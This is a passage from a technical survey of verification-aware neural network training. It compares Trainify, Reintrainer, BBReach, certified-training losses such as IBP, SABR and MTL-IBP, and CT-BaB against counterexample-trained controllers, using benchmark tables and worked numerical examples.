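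| Tora | Stays in the safe region for a set number of steps | 1,132 s; 1,242 s | Proved in 1,271 s; 6,829 s | 0; 0 |

*Average per round of the loop.

Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and specification, and Verisig 2.0 proved 8. Verisig does not support six of the other eight. Simulation found violations in the remaining two, so no sound verifier could have proved them. The comparison also changes the network and the verifier together, because Trainify's model checker needs cells that a conventional network doesn't have. Simulation found violations in only 3 of the 16 cases with conventional networks. The results are therefore stronger evidence that cells make controllers easier to verify than that they make them safer.

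Verification time depended little on network size. On the first Mountain Car specification, it rose by 9% when the hidden layers grew from 16 to 200 units, while Verisig's rose about 80-fold. Each training round usually took somewhat longer than with conventional training, and about twice as long on Tora. Jin, Tian and colleagues report averages per round but not the number of rounds or the final number of cells, so it is unclear how long a full run took or how much splitting the proofs needed.

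The average reward over 100 episodes was higher with Trainify for four of the ten networks, equal for four and lower for two. The differences were small. With the smaller network on Mountain Car, for example, Trainify scored −112 and conventional training scored −116. Both lower scores were on B2 (−29 against −26 and −27 against −24), but there the conventional networks sometimes missed the target region. Trainify's controllers also lost reward more slowly when the researchers added moderate random noise to the states, because a slightly altered state often stays in the same cell.

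### What coarse cells cost

In the one-number example, the two-cell controller has to push by at least 0.4 even when the system is exactly at the target. The controller meets the safety specification, but the system never settles. Jin, Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of performance loss by training controllers with three cell sizes. On Pendulum, all three sizes worked about equally well, while finer cells gave better results on Mountain Car and CartPole. They recommend starting with coarse cells and refining them until the reward matches that of a conventional controller.

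A rival group, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), reran Trainify on the same six tasks in *Reinfier and Reintrainer* and found larger losses in performance. On Pendulum, Trainify's average reward was −329 with its original training settings and −355 with settings tuned for conventional training, compared with −143 for conventional training itself. Jin, Tian and colleagues had reported −131 for Trainify, though with a different network. In the rerun, the final Trainify networks also violated the specifications for Mountain Car, CartPole and Tora.

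The Mountain Car and CartPole specifications were new. One forbids the car from accelerating left while it moves right at high speed through the bottom of the valley. But the Tora specification and network sizes closely match ones for which Jin, Tian and colleagues report a proof. The two groups used different verifiers and may have checked different numbers of steps, so it is hard to tell which result is right. Yang, Zheng and Chen attribute the failures to Trainify's reliance on splitting, which doesn't stop the network from choosing unwanted actions.

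Reintrainer keeps the states exact and uses the verifier's result to adjust the reward. When a proof fails, it looks for the strictest weaker version of the specification that the network meets. The gap between that version and the original helps set the penalty for violations during training. Reintrainer proved the specifications on all six tasks. It took 809 seconds on Pendulum, while Trainify took at least 5,923, but Trainify was faster on Mountain Car, CartPole and B2.

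The only evidence that the gap itself helps comes from Pendulum. Over 20 repetitions, the average reward was −144.8 with the full method, −153.7 with a fixed penalty for each violation, and −146.5 with no penalty. The advantage over the fixed penalty is fairly clear, but the difference from no penalty is well within the variation between runs.

### The number of cells and the model of the system

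The number of cells grows rapidly with the number of state variables, though the verifier needs to visit only those that the system can reach. Jin, Zhang and colleagues used a Mountain Car grid with about 25 billion cells, of which the verifier visited 1.3 million in 19 minutes. The resulting proof covers only starting positions between −0.5001 and −0.5. For CartPole and a platoon of four cars, they stopped after 10 million cells, which took about four and six hours respectively. They had found no violation by then, but this isn't a proof because the unvisited cells might contain one.

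*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) limits this growth by merging neighbouring boxes of reachable states after each step. The proof stays sound but becomes less precise, because the merged boxes include some states that the system can't reach. The paper's tool, BBReach, also covers the motion between time steps, which Trainify's diagram leaves out. It replaces the separate lookup with a fixed first layer that rounds each variable to the limits of its cell.

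BBReach verified all 28 combinations of four networks and seven tasks, which had two to six state variables. On conventional networks of the same design, the verifier Polar verified 24 combinations, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 it supports. On the six-variable task, BBReach took about 15 seconds on one processor core for both a small and a larger network of one type, while Polar took 84 seconds for the small network and 677 seconds for the larger one. Polar was faster on several small networks.

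However, BBReach uses a uniform grid that researchers fix before training, so a failed proof doesn't change the cells. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number of reachable boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case. They suggest using fewer, larger cells and letting the action vary linearly within each one.

All these proofs also depend on equations that describe how the system moves. Trainify assumes that the equations are known and that each action has exactly one outcome. Jin, Zhang and colleagues argue that this is generally true of safety-critical systems. They allow for errors by enlarging each box of next states by a chosen margin, so the proof covers any error up to that margin at every step. On Mountain Car, a margin of 0.0001 in position tripled the number of cells visited to 3.9 million and increased verification time from 19 minutes to about an hour.

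## Training on bounds around individual examples

Dividing the input space into regions or cells works for controllers because they have few inputs, but an image classifier has thousands. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Halving the range of each number once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Researchers who train image classifiers therefore draw one small box around each training example and compute a bound over that box, instead of trying to cover the whole input space.

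The specification for such a box is local robustness. Given an example x with label y and a radius ε, the network must assign y to every input in which each number differs from the corresponding number in x by at most ε. With ε = 2/255, each colour value may change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. Albarghouthi describes robustness as the most-studied correctness property of neural networks, partly because it is generic. Unlike the aircraft rules, it doesn't need an expert to choose distances and speeds, because the training labels supply the output condition.

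### The verified loss

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. For each wrong class i, let uᵢ be a verifier's upper bound, over the whole box, on that class's score minus the right class's score. If every uᵢ is negative, the right class scores highest everywhere in the box, so the network is provably robust there.

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one example this is ln(1 + sum of exp(dᵢ)), where dᵢ is the same difference between scores, computed at the example itself. Putting the bounds in place of the differences gives the verified loss:

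L_ver = ln(1 + sum of exp(uᵢ)), summed over the wrong classes.

The loss rises with each difference, so L_ver is at least as large as the ordinary loss at any point in the box. A value below ln 2 (about 0.69) is a proof, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1, so every uᵢ is negative.

In ART, a proved region has zero loss and no influence on the weights, whereas the verified loss never reaches zero. With two classes, its slope with respect to the bound is 0.62 at u = 0.5, where the proof fails, and 0.05 at u = −3, where it succeeds by a wide margin. Unproved examples therefore have most of the influence, but proved ones keep a little, which makes later updates somewhat less likely to break their proofs.

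Trainers usually mix the verified loss with the ordinary loss L:

κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_ver.

Sven Gowal and colleagues gradually lowered κ from 1 to 0 while raising the radius from 0 to its final value. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that this kept training stable but took hundreds of epochs. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened this process by using better starting weights and adding a penalty term.

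### From optimisation problems to intervals

In 2018, several groups published methods that train on such bounds. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the bounds. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter treated the search for the worst input as an optimisation problem and took the bound from an easier, relaxed version of it. DiffAI, by Matthew Mirman and colleagues, propagated zonotopes and related shapes through the network.

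Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, objected that solving an optimisation problem for every example in every training step takes too much computation. They used the known fact that any values of the relaxed problem's auxiliary numbers, called dual variables, give a valid bound, and that poor values only make it looser. A second neural network can therefore predict these values without making the bound invalid. Dvijotham and colleagues trained the two networks together, one to classify and the other to keep the bound tight. As far as they knew, they obtained the first nontrivial proofs of robustness for CIFAR-10.

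Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues also introduced in 2018, is much simpler. It applies the interval rules layer by layer. If a box has centre c and half-width r, a linear layer with weights W and constants b turns the centre into Wc + b and the half-width into |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bound propagation for the output. During training, it can shift gradually from this mixture to intervals alone. CT-BaB later adopted a very similar mixture.

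### Optimising only part of the bound

Interval training restricts a network because the half-width rule uses |W|, which drops the signs of the weights. Two contributions that cancel on every real input therefore add up in the bound, as the two terms of relu(x) − x do. To reduce the bound, training has to shrink the weights or avoid combinations that rely on cancellation. This limits what the network can compute and lowers its clean accuracy, the fraction of unaltered test examples it classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, Shi and colleagues' version of interval training reached 66.84% clean accuracy and 52.85% certified accuracy.

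ART and CT-BaB loosen this restriction by splitting regions, which isn't practical for a network with 3,072 inputs. Training can instead use a loss that counts only part of the bound and leave the proof to branch and bound. As with training on counterexamples, soundness then depends only on the final check.

SABR, from Müller, Eckert and colleagues' *Certified Training* (2022), computes the interval bound on a smaller box inside the full one. Let B(x, ε) be the box of radius ε around x, and let L_IBP(x′, τ) be the verified loss on a box of radius τ around x′. The loss is

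L_SABR = max of L_IBP(x′, τ) over all x′ in B(x, ε − τ),

where τ is usually much smaller than ε. Limiting x′ to B(x, ε − τ) keeps the small box inside the full one. A gradient search for misclassified inputs, the projected gradient descent familiar from Cersyve, chooses where to put it. If τ is a tenth of ε, the small box fills only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the full box's volume for a CIFAR-10 picture. Its position therefore matters a great deal.

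MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives its bound less weight. De Palma and colleagues define it in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) as

L_MTL = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv,

where L_adv is the ordinary loss at the worst input that a gradient search finds. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, which uses only the points found by the search, and setting it to 1 gives interval training. A related loss, CC-IBP, mixes the score differences before applying the cross-entropy formula instead of mixing the two losses afterwards.

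On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues reported 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy for SABR, which is 12 and 10 percentage points higher than Shi and colleagues' interval training. In a separate evaluation on the full test set, they certified 62.57% of the images. A search for misclassified inputs found none for 65.76% of the images, so only about 3% remained undecided.

These gains depend on the final verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the published settings and checked them with CROWN alone, without branching. CROWN certified 46.29% of test examples for SABR and 53.21% for interval training, so the older method would have seemed better if only a fast verifier had been available.

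### A mixed loss in numbers

Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single input, and the training example is x = 0 with a radius of 1. Let the score of the wrong class minus that of the right class be

d(x) = relu(x) − x − 1.5.

The true maximum of d on [−1, 1] is −0.5, at x = −1, so the network is robust. Interval propagation bounds relu(x) and −x each by 1, which gives an upper bound of 0.5 on d, so the proof fails.

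| Where the loss comes from | Value of d | Loss, ln(1 + exp(d)) |
|---|---|---|
| The example itself, x = 0 | −1.5 | 0.201 |
| The worst real input, x = −1 | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| The interval bound on [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.974 |

If the search finds x = −1, MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.1 × 0.974 + 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.524. This is only slightly above the true worst case, so the spurious part of the bound has little effect on the weights. SABR with τ = 0.2 puts its box at [−1, −0.6]. The ReLU outputs 0 everywhere in that box, so the bound is −0.5 and the loss is exactly 0.474.

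However, a gradient search that starts at x = 0.5 does not move, because d equals −1.5 for every positive x and its slope there is 0. L_adv is then 0.201 and L_MTL is 0.279, well below the true worst case of 0.474. SABR's box around 0.5 gives 0.287, which is also too low. Such errors can hide a real violation. If the constant in d were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the network would misclassify every input below −0.9, but the same failed search would give an MTL-IBP loss of about 0.45. A verified loss that low would prove that the network misclassifies no input in the region.

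*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) points out that SABR's loss is not a sound approximation of robustness. With an exact maximum, the loss would be an upper limit on the worst case, because the possible small boxes together cover the whole region and one of them must contain the worst input. MTL-IBP's loss would also be an upper limit if the search always found the worst input. Neither guarantee holds in practice because the search can miss the worst case. SABR's implementation weakens its guarantee further by multiplying the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU.

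### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter bounds trained worse networks, the opposite of what we would expect if loose bounds restrict a network too much. They trained the same network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with each of five kinds of bound, and used a radius of 0.3 for the final test. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, by plotting how many examples the bound certifies as the radius grows and taking the area under the curve.

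| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid of zonotopes and intervals (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without a shift to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, equivalent to DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hybrid bound is strictly tighter than intervals, so for any given weights it certifies every example that intervals certify. The best network for the hybrid bound must therefore certify at least as many examples as the best network for intervals. Training with the hybrid bound nevertheless certified three points fewer, so gradient descent must have failed to find better weights.

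Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. In a discontinuous loss, a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. A highly sensitive loss curves sharply as the weights change, so the gradient is unreliable beyond a very small step. CROWN, CROWN-IBP and the hybrid all produce discontinuous losses, while intervals produce a continuous loss with low sensitivity. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but improving one property often made another worse.

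*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a jump in DeepPoly's lower bound with a network that has one weight w and computes relu(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1]. DeepPoly bounds the ReLU from below by a line of slope 1 if its input range extends further above zero than below, and by a line of slope 0 otherwise. The range here is [w − 1, w + 1], so the slope changes at w = 0. The lower bound on the output is therefore w when w is positive and 1 otherwise.

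Suppose a program minimises this bound by gradient descent, starting at w = 0.5. The gradient moves w towards 0, where the bound is also close to 0. A step past 0 raises the bound to 1, and because the bound is flat there, the gradient can't move w back. The true minimum output is 1 for every w up to 1, and interval propagation computes it exactly. So the bound that is tighter on whole networks is looser and harder to optimise than interval propagation on this neuron. The DeepPoly bounds that Lin and colleagues used for ART involve the same choice of slopes.

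Balauca and colleagues respond by smoothing the loss. Training minimises the loss averaged over small random changes to the weights, drawn from a normal distribution. This average has no jumps, and its local minima are shallower. It can't be computed exactly, so they estimate it in two ways. One uses only loss values and also works for bounds that have no gradient, while the other averages gradients and is up to 40 times faster.

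In the main illustration, smoothing raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly training from 90.04% to 91.88% with the faster method, but lowered that of interval training from 91.23% to 90.46%. DeepPoly therefore beat interval training only with smoothing, which supports the view that optimisation was the obstacle. But the best result improved by only 0.65 points, and the amount of smoothing needs careful tuning. On a small network, a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, while a value fifty times smaller left it in place and a value ten times larger flattened the loss almost completely.

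### Penalising the size of the output set

The methods so far reduce the enclosing shape to its worst corner. Koller, Ladner and Althoff use the whole shape in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024). They enclose the outputs for each training box in a zonotope Y and minimise

(1 − β)·L(centre of Y) + β·‖Y‖/ε.

The first term rewards the right label at the centre, the second penalises the size of the set, and the weight β sets the balance between them. The size ‖Y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the multipliers on the zonotope's shared variables, divided by the number of outputs. For a single output of 2 + 3a + 4b, where a and b are the shared variables, the size is √(9 + 16) = 5. Its derivatives with respect to the two multipliers are 3/5 and 4/5, so a gradient step shrinks the larger one faster. Every point in the set has its own gradient, and the size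 penalty pulls each point towards the centre.

The size penalty doesn't depend on whether the proof succeeds. It keeps shrinking the set even when the correct class already leads by a wide margin, and it shrinks the set in all directions, including those that can't change the predicted label. But a smaller set is easier to verify. Koller and colleagues want to prove robustness with one zonotope calculation per image and no branching, and they call the share of test examples proved this way fast-verified accuracy.

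They compared their method with interval training, SABR and the adversarial training method TRADES on a six-layer network. Each entry below gives clean accuracy, then fast-verified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | TRADES | Interval training | SABR | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.4%; 0% | 97.8%; 95.6% | 97.9%; 92.8% | 98.8%; 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.0%; 0% | 46.5%; 36.8% | 54.2%; 40.0% | 63.9%; 37.8% |
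| SVHN (house numbers), 0.01 | 91.3%; 0% | 72.3%; 46.9% | 81.8%; 12.6% | 82.7%; 39.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 28.1%; 0% | 9.6%; 2.9% | 13.7%; 3.7% | 16.7%; 0.02% |

Set-based training had higher clean accuracy than interval training and SABR on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was almost ten points higher than SABR's, but its fast-verified accuracy was about two points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its verified accuracy was almost zero. The table also disadvantages SABR, because its designers intended a stronger verifier to complete the proof. The figures are averages over the best three of five runs.

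A small output set can still cross the boundary between two classes, so small size alone does not guarantee a proof. On MNIST, set-based training produced output sets less than half as large as those from interval training, but its fast-verified accuracy was only 0.3 points higher.

Two further MNIST tests help explain where the benefit comes from. One removed the size penalty by setting β = 0. Fast-verified accuracy was still 89.4%, compared with 94.0% at the best setting, β = 0.1. The centre of a zonotope differs from the network's output for the unaltered picture, because each ReLU whose input can take either sign shifts the centre by an amount that depends on the bounds. Training on the centre may therefore already favour tight bounds. The other test replaced the zonotopes in the loss with intervals, which lowered fast-verified accuracy from 96.1% to 95.4% and clean accuracy from 98.6%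 to 97.8%. The tighter shape trained the better network, contrary to the paradox, but the final check also used zonotopes, which may favour networks trained with them.

### Set-based reinforcement learning

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to controllers that receive inaccurate sensor readings. It builds on a standard algorithm that trains an actor network to choose an action for each state and a critic network to estimate the total future reward of taking that action.

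1. Draw a box of radius ε around the observed state and propagate it through the actor as a zonotope, which encloses every action that a sensor error could cause.
2. Execute an action at the centre of this set, with some random variation for exploration, and store the resulting reward and next state.
3. Train the critic to predict the reward, with a penalty on the size of its output set.
4. Update the actor to increase the reward predicted for the central action and to shrink the set of possible actions.

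The penalty is the logarithm of the set's width. For the earlier multipliers of 3 and 4, the width is 14 and the derivative with respect to each multiplier is 1/7. Halving the set doubles these derivatives, so the pressure towards smaller sets increases as the set shrinks. A version that requires less computation omits the critic's sets and penalises only the actor's.

This loss does not include a safety specification. Training makes the actor less sensitive to sensor errors, and a separate verifier then computes bounds that contain every state the whole system can reach. On the four tasks, which include a pendulum and two models of a quadrotor, this verifier could guarantee good performance for sensor errors up to nine times larger than with other training methods. Training on single adversarial readings did not improve guaranteed performance over ordinary training.

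On a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues checked the controllers with four verifiers. CORA, which also supplied the training bounds, took 2 seconds to verify the set-based controller and 423 to verify the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach took 21 and 130 seconds, respectively. The other two verified only the set-based controller. Since CROWN-Reach doesn't use zonotopes, the shapes used in training, the benefit is not limited to verifiers that do.

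The set-based controllers are also more cautious. With the actor-only penalty, the simpler quadrotor reaches its target more slowly, and when sensor errors are small it can perform worse than with an ordinary controller. For the same quadrotor, ten rounds of training took 1.6 seconds with the ordinary method, 2.8 with the faster set-based version and 7.9 with the full one. Existing verifiers could not handle the equations of motion for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so the evidence for Hopper comes only from simulated attacks.

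*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends the approach to the kind of certificate that Cersyve trains on counterexamples. Its loss covers entire sets of the certificate network's outputs instead of single points.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Every method here has a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as α in MTL-IBP or the size of SABR's small box. Most papers report one configuration per method, so if one method's network has higher clean accuracy and another's has higher certified accuracy, the difference may come from the settings rather than the methods.

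Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the full range of trade-offs. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search tried 300 configurations to find ones that scored high on both accuracies. It varied general settings, such as the learning rate, and settings specific to each method. To save time, the search estimated certified accuracy with fast verifiers. α,β-CROWN then checked a representative selection of the best networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Each method's resulting curve consists of the configurations that no other configuration of that method beats on both measures. The search used the test pictures, which inflates the figures.

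The table compares some of these configurations with results from CTBench, an earlier benchmark by Yuhao Mao and colleagues that tuned each method mainly for certified accuracy. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Method | CTBench | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval training | 67.49%; 55.99% | 69.18%; 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60%; 57.11% | 76.33%; 60.94% |
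| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86%; 63.61% | 80.15%; 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82%; 64.41% | 79.87%; 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval training | 48.51%; 35.28% | 50.98%; 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25%; 32.59% | 52.47%; 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71%; 35.34% | 56.06%; 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28%; 35.41% | 54.18%; 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Interval training | 26.77%; 19.82% | 32.12%; 21.60% |
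| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44%; 22.14% | 30.82%; 22.20% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58%; 20.96% | 42.10%; 27.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97%; 27.73% | 39.75%; 30.67% |

At the small radii, the losses that use only part of the bound still clearly outperform interval training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR beats it by 11 points in clean accuracy and more than 8 in certified accuracy, with equal tuning effort for both. Of the two newer methods, SABR has the higher clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and MTL-IBP the higher certified accuracy. CTBench had reported lower accuracy for SABR than for MTL-IBP on both measures.

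The methods are much closer at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues find that all four contribute to the combined curve, with interval training and CROWN-IBP strongest where clean accuracy is high. The configurations in the table don't show that pattern, since SABR has the highest clean accuracy and interval training the highest certified accuracy. But the ranking by certified accuracy means little, because the four methods differ by only about one point. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, well-tuned interval training certified 94.00% of test examples, slightly more than either newer method.

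The older methods improved partly because the search kept some of the ordinary loss in the mixture for longer. Later researchers had dropped the gradual change in κ as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found it important for both interval training and CROWN-IBP.

Their results also qualify the paradox. CROWN-IBP has a setting that controls how far it shifts from its tighter bounds to plain intervals by the end of training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it worked best when the tighter bounds kept considerable weight. The resulting networks beat those from interval training by 7 points in clean accuracy and 5 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, it needed an almost complete shift to intervals.

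## Bounds or counterexamples: the direct comparisons

For image classifiers, the most successful recent losses combine a verifier's bound with the worst point a search finds. For specifications that cover a large region, most researchers have relied mainly on one signal or the other. Only a few experiments compare the two, and they don't all measure the same thing. A fair comparison would measure how much provable behaviour each signal gives for the same total effort, counting both training and the final proof.

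### How each signal can fail

A larger version of the one-weight example shows how each signal can fail. The network takes six inputs between 0 and 1, computes a·relu(x) − x for each and adds up the results, with a = 1. The output is 0 everywhere, which meets the specification that it be at most 0.6. A search therefore finds no counterexample, and training on counterexamples leaves the network unchanged. But on any piece of the input box, interval propagation gives an upper bound equal to the sum of the piece's six widths. This bound proves the specification only if the sum is at most 0.6, and such a piece fills at most a millionth of the box, so the proof takes at least a million pieces.

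Training on the bound over the whole box reduces a to 0.1, after which one piece is enough. However, when all six inputs are 1, the network now outputs −5.4 instead of 0. Splitting during training gives a compromise. With each input's range cut into five, there are 15,625 pieces and a only has to fall to 0.5. (Linear bounds would prove the original network correct at once, so the severity of both problems depends on the verifier.)

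This example illustrates why Shi and colleagues object to training on counterexamples. Such training lowers the violation at particular points, but the final verifier has to bound it over whole regions, and nothing in the training makes those bounds tight. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) argue instead that a low-compute search for violations, with some well-chosen extra loss terms, is enough to guide training if a strong verifier completes the proof afterwards.

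Koller and colleagues' results for image classifiers support the objection for weak verifiers, since their adversarially trained networks had a fast-verified accuracy of 0%. A stronger verifier that uses branch and bound might have verified some of the test examples.

### Eight aircraft networks

Lin and colleagues compared ART with training on points, using eight ACAS Xu networks that together cover all ten specifications. One set of runs used 5,000 points sampled from the specifications' input regions, and the other used counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal. Both used ART's distance from the output condition as the loss, computed at single points instead of over an enclosing shape, and kept the original training set to preserve accuracy. Lin and colleagues stopped the counterexample runs after 20 epochs because they saw no further improvement.

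The paper shows the correctness rates and accuracy changes in bar charts without printed values, and the axis for accuracy changes extends down to a loss of 20 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training failed to enforce the specifications in most cases and could greatly reduce accuracy. ART with refinement made every ACAS Xu network provably safe and reduced accuracy by about four points on average.

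Using the same distance for points and shapes makes this a fairly direct comparison of the two signals. But the counterexample training may have been weak. The paper doesn't make clear whether the program ran ReluVal again after the weights changed. If it collected counterexamples only from the original networks, training would have missed any violations its own updates introduced. Many of the sampled points may also have added nothing to the loss, because a point contributes only if the network violates the specification there. If violations fill 1% of a region, only about 50 of 5,000 random points contribute.

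Neither set of runs used the gradient search that lets later methods such as Cersyve collect fresh counterexamples in large batches. The experiment is therefore evidence against two simple ways of training on points, but it provides little evidence about the later methods.

### CT-BaB and counterexample-trained controllers

The larger comparison uses the controllers of Yang, Dai and colleagues as its baseline. Their method trains a controller and a Lyapunov function on states where a gradient search finds violations, then uses α,β-CROWN for the proof. CT-BaB keeps the same network architectures and the same form of the stability condition. The 2024 version of CT-BaB shares three authors with the baseline paper, so its team knew the baseline well.

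The table gives the time that α,β-CROWN took for the final proof and the volume of the proved region of attraction. CT-BaB has two times for each system, because the verifier can start from the whole box or from the regions left by training.

| System | Proof time, baseline | Proof time, CT-BaB, whole box | Proof time, CT-BaB, training regions | Volume, baseline | Volume, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
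| Pendulum, strong motor | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239.04 | 505.4 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 25 s | 12.0 s | 2.2 s | 187.20 | 457.9 |
| Pendulum, output | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.23 |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 18.27 | 20.79 |
| Path tracking, weak steering | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 10.53 | 14.03 |
| Cart and pole | – | 68 s | 2.7 s | – | 1.35 |
| Vertical take-off | – | 109 s | 16 s | – | 46.95 |
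| Quadrotor | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.39 |
| Quadrotor, output | 8.9 h | Over 12 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

CT-BaB proved a larger region than the baseline on all seven systems that have one. Its regions range from 14% larger for path tracking with strong steering to about 16 times as large for the quadrotor and 164 times as large for the quadrotor with output feedback. For the cart and pole, the only comparison is with an older counterexample method by Junlin Wu and colleagues, which proved a region with a volume of 0.037.

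For a given ratio of widths, the volume ratio grows quickly with the number of variables. The quadrotor has six variables, so a region 1.6 times as wide in every direction has about 16 times the volume. With eight variables, a volume ratio of 164 corresponds to regions about 1.9 times as wide. The strong-motor pendulum's volume ratio of 2.1 corresponds to 1.45 times the width. The advantage therefore grows much less from small systems to large ones when measured by width than when measured by volume.

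The proof times starting from the whole box are the better test of the training signal, because neither controller then benefits from a list of regions. On the five small systems with a baseline, CT-BaB's proofs took between a half and roughly a third of the baseline's time. On the quadrotor, the proof took 144 seconds instead of 1.1 hours, about 27 times faster, although it covered a much larger region. Shi and colleagues timed the baseline's training by running its released code, but don't say whether they also reran its verification. If they didn't, different hardware might explain a twofold difference but is unlikely to explain the quadrotor result.

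For output feedback, however, the elevenfold speed-up in the paper's abstract depends on loading the training regions. When the verifier started from the whole box instead, it ran longer than the baseline's 8.9 hours without finishing. But CT-BaB had a much larger region to verify, so this doesn't show that its controller would take longer to verify than the baseline on a region of equal size.

### The same effort

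On the largest systems, CT-BaB's proofs are quick but come after much longer training. Shi and colleagues report total times for five systems, in which CT-BaB loads the training regions for its proofs.

| System | Training, baseline | Total, baseline | Training, CT-BaB | Total, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min | 8.9 min | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, output | 7.3 min | 8.8 min | 11.8 min | 11.9 min |
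| Path tracking | 12.4 min | 13.1 min | 3.3 min | 3.4 min |
| Quadrotor | 8.1 min | 1.24 h | 1.5 h | 1.51 h |
| Quadrotor, output | 7.5 min | 9.02 h | 2.0 h | 2.8 h |

CT-BaB produced a larger proved region in less total time on three of the five systems. On the other two, it also proved a larger region but took longer, so these results don't show which method would prove more in equal time. Training the quadrotor with CT-BaB took 11 times as long as with the baseline. Nobody reports how the baseline would have done with an hour and a half of training, or whether it would have stopped improving much sooner.

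The totals also leave out CT-BaB's search for the best target share, and Shi and colleagues don't report how many runs it took. The baseline instead requires someone to choose the states that the region of attraction should include, using a classical linear controller as a guide.

Each method has its own loss term for enlarging the region of attraction, and the two terms choose states differently, which affects the volumes. CT-BaB's larger regions could come from its bounds, its enlargement term or both. The boxes may also matter, because a region of attraction can't extend beyond the box the method searches. Shi and colleagues describe their systems as following earlier work and list one box for each system, but don't separately state which box each baseline controller used.

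CT-BaB's loss also includes a point term, so the comparison is between bounds combined with points and points alone. Shi and colleagues publish no run without that term. They also publish no run that removes only the bounds from CT-BaB, which would be the most direct test of what the bounds add.

### A rerun with five random starts

The volumes in the main comparison have no error bars. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran both methods five times per system. They used the 2024 version of CT-BaB and compared both methods with a new counterexample-based method of their own. Each entry below gives the mean volume of the region of attraction, then the number of successful runs out of five.

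| System | Baseline | CT-BaB | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.4; 4 | 20.2; 4 | 57.6; 5 |
| Double integrator | 18.2; 3 | 130.3; 3 | 302.5; 5 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 70.6; 5 | 487.5; 4 | 2,946.5; 5 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 217.3; 3 | 306.3; 2 | 1,169.2; 5 |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 24.1; 5 | 15.3; 3 | 122.0; 5 |
| Path tracking, weak steering | 14.9; 5 | 12.5; 5 | 73.8; 5 |
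| Quadrotor | 2.3; 5 | 44.5; 4 | 6.6 million; 5* |

*Checked by a search for counterexamples, without a formal proof.

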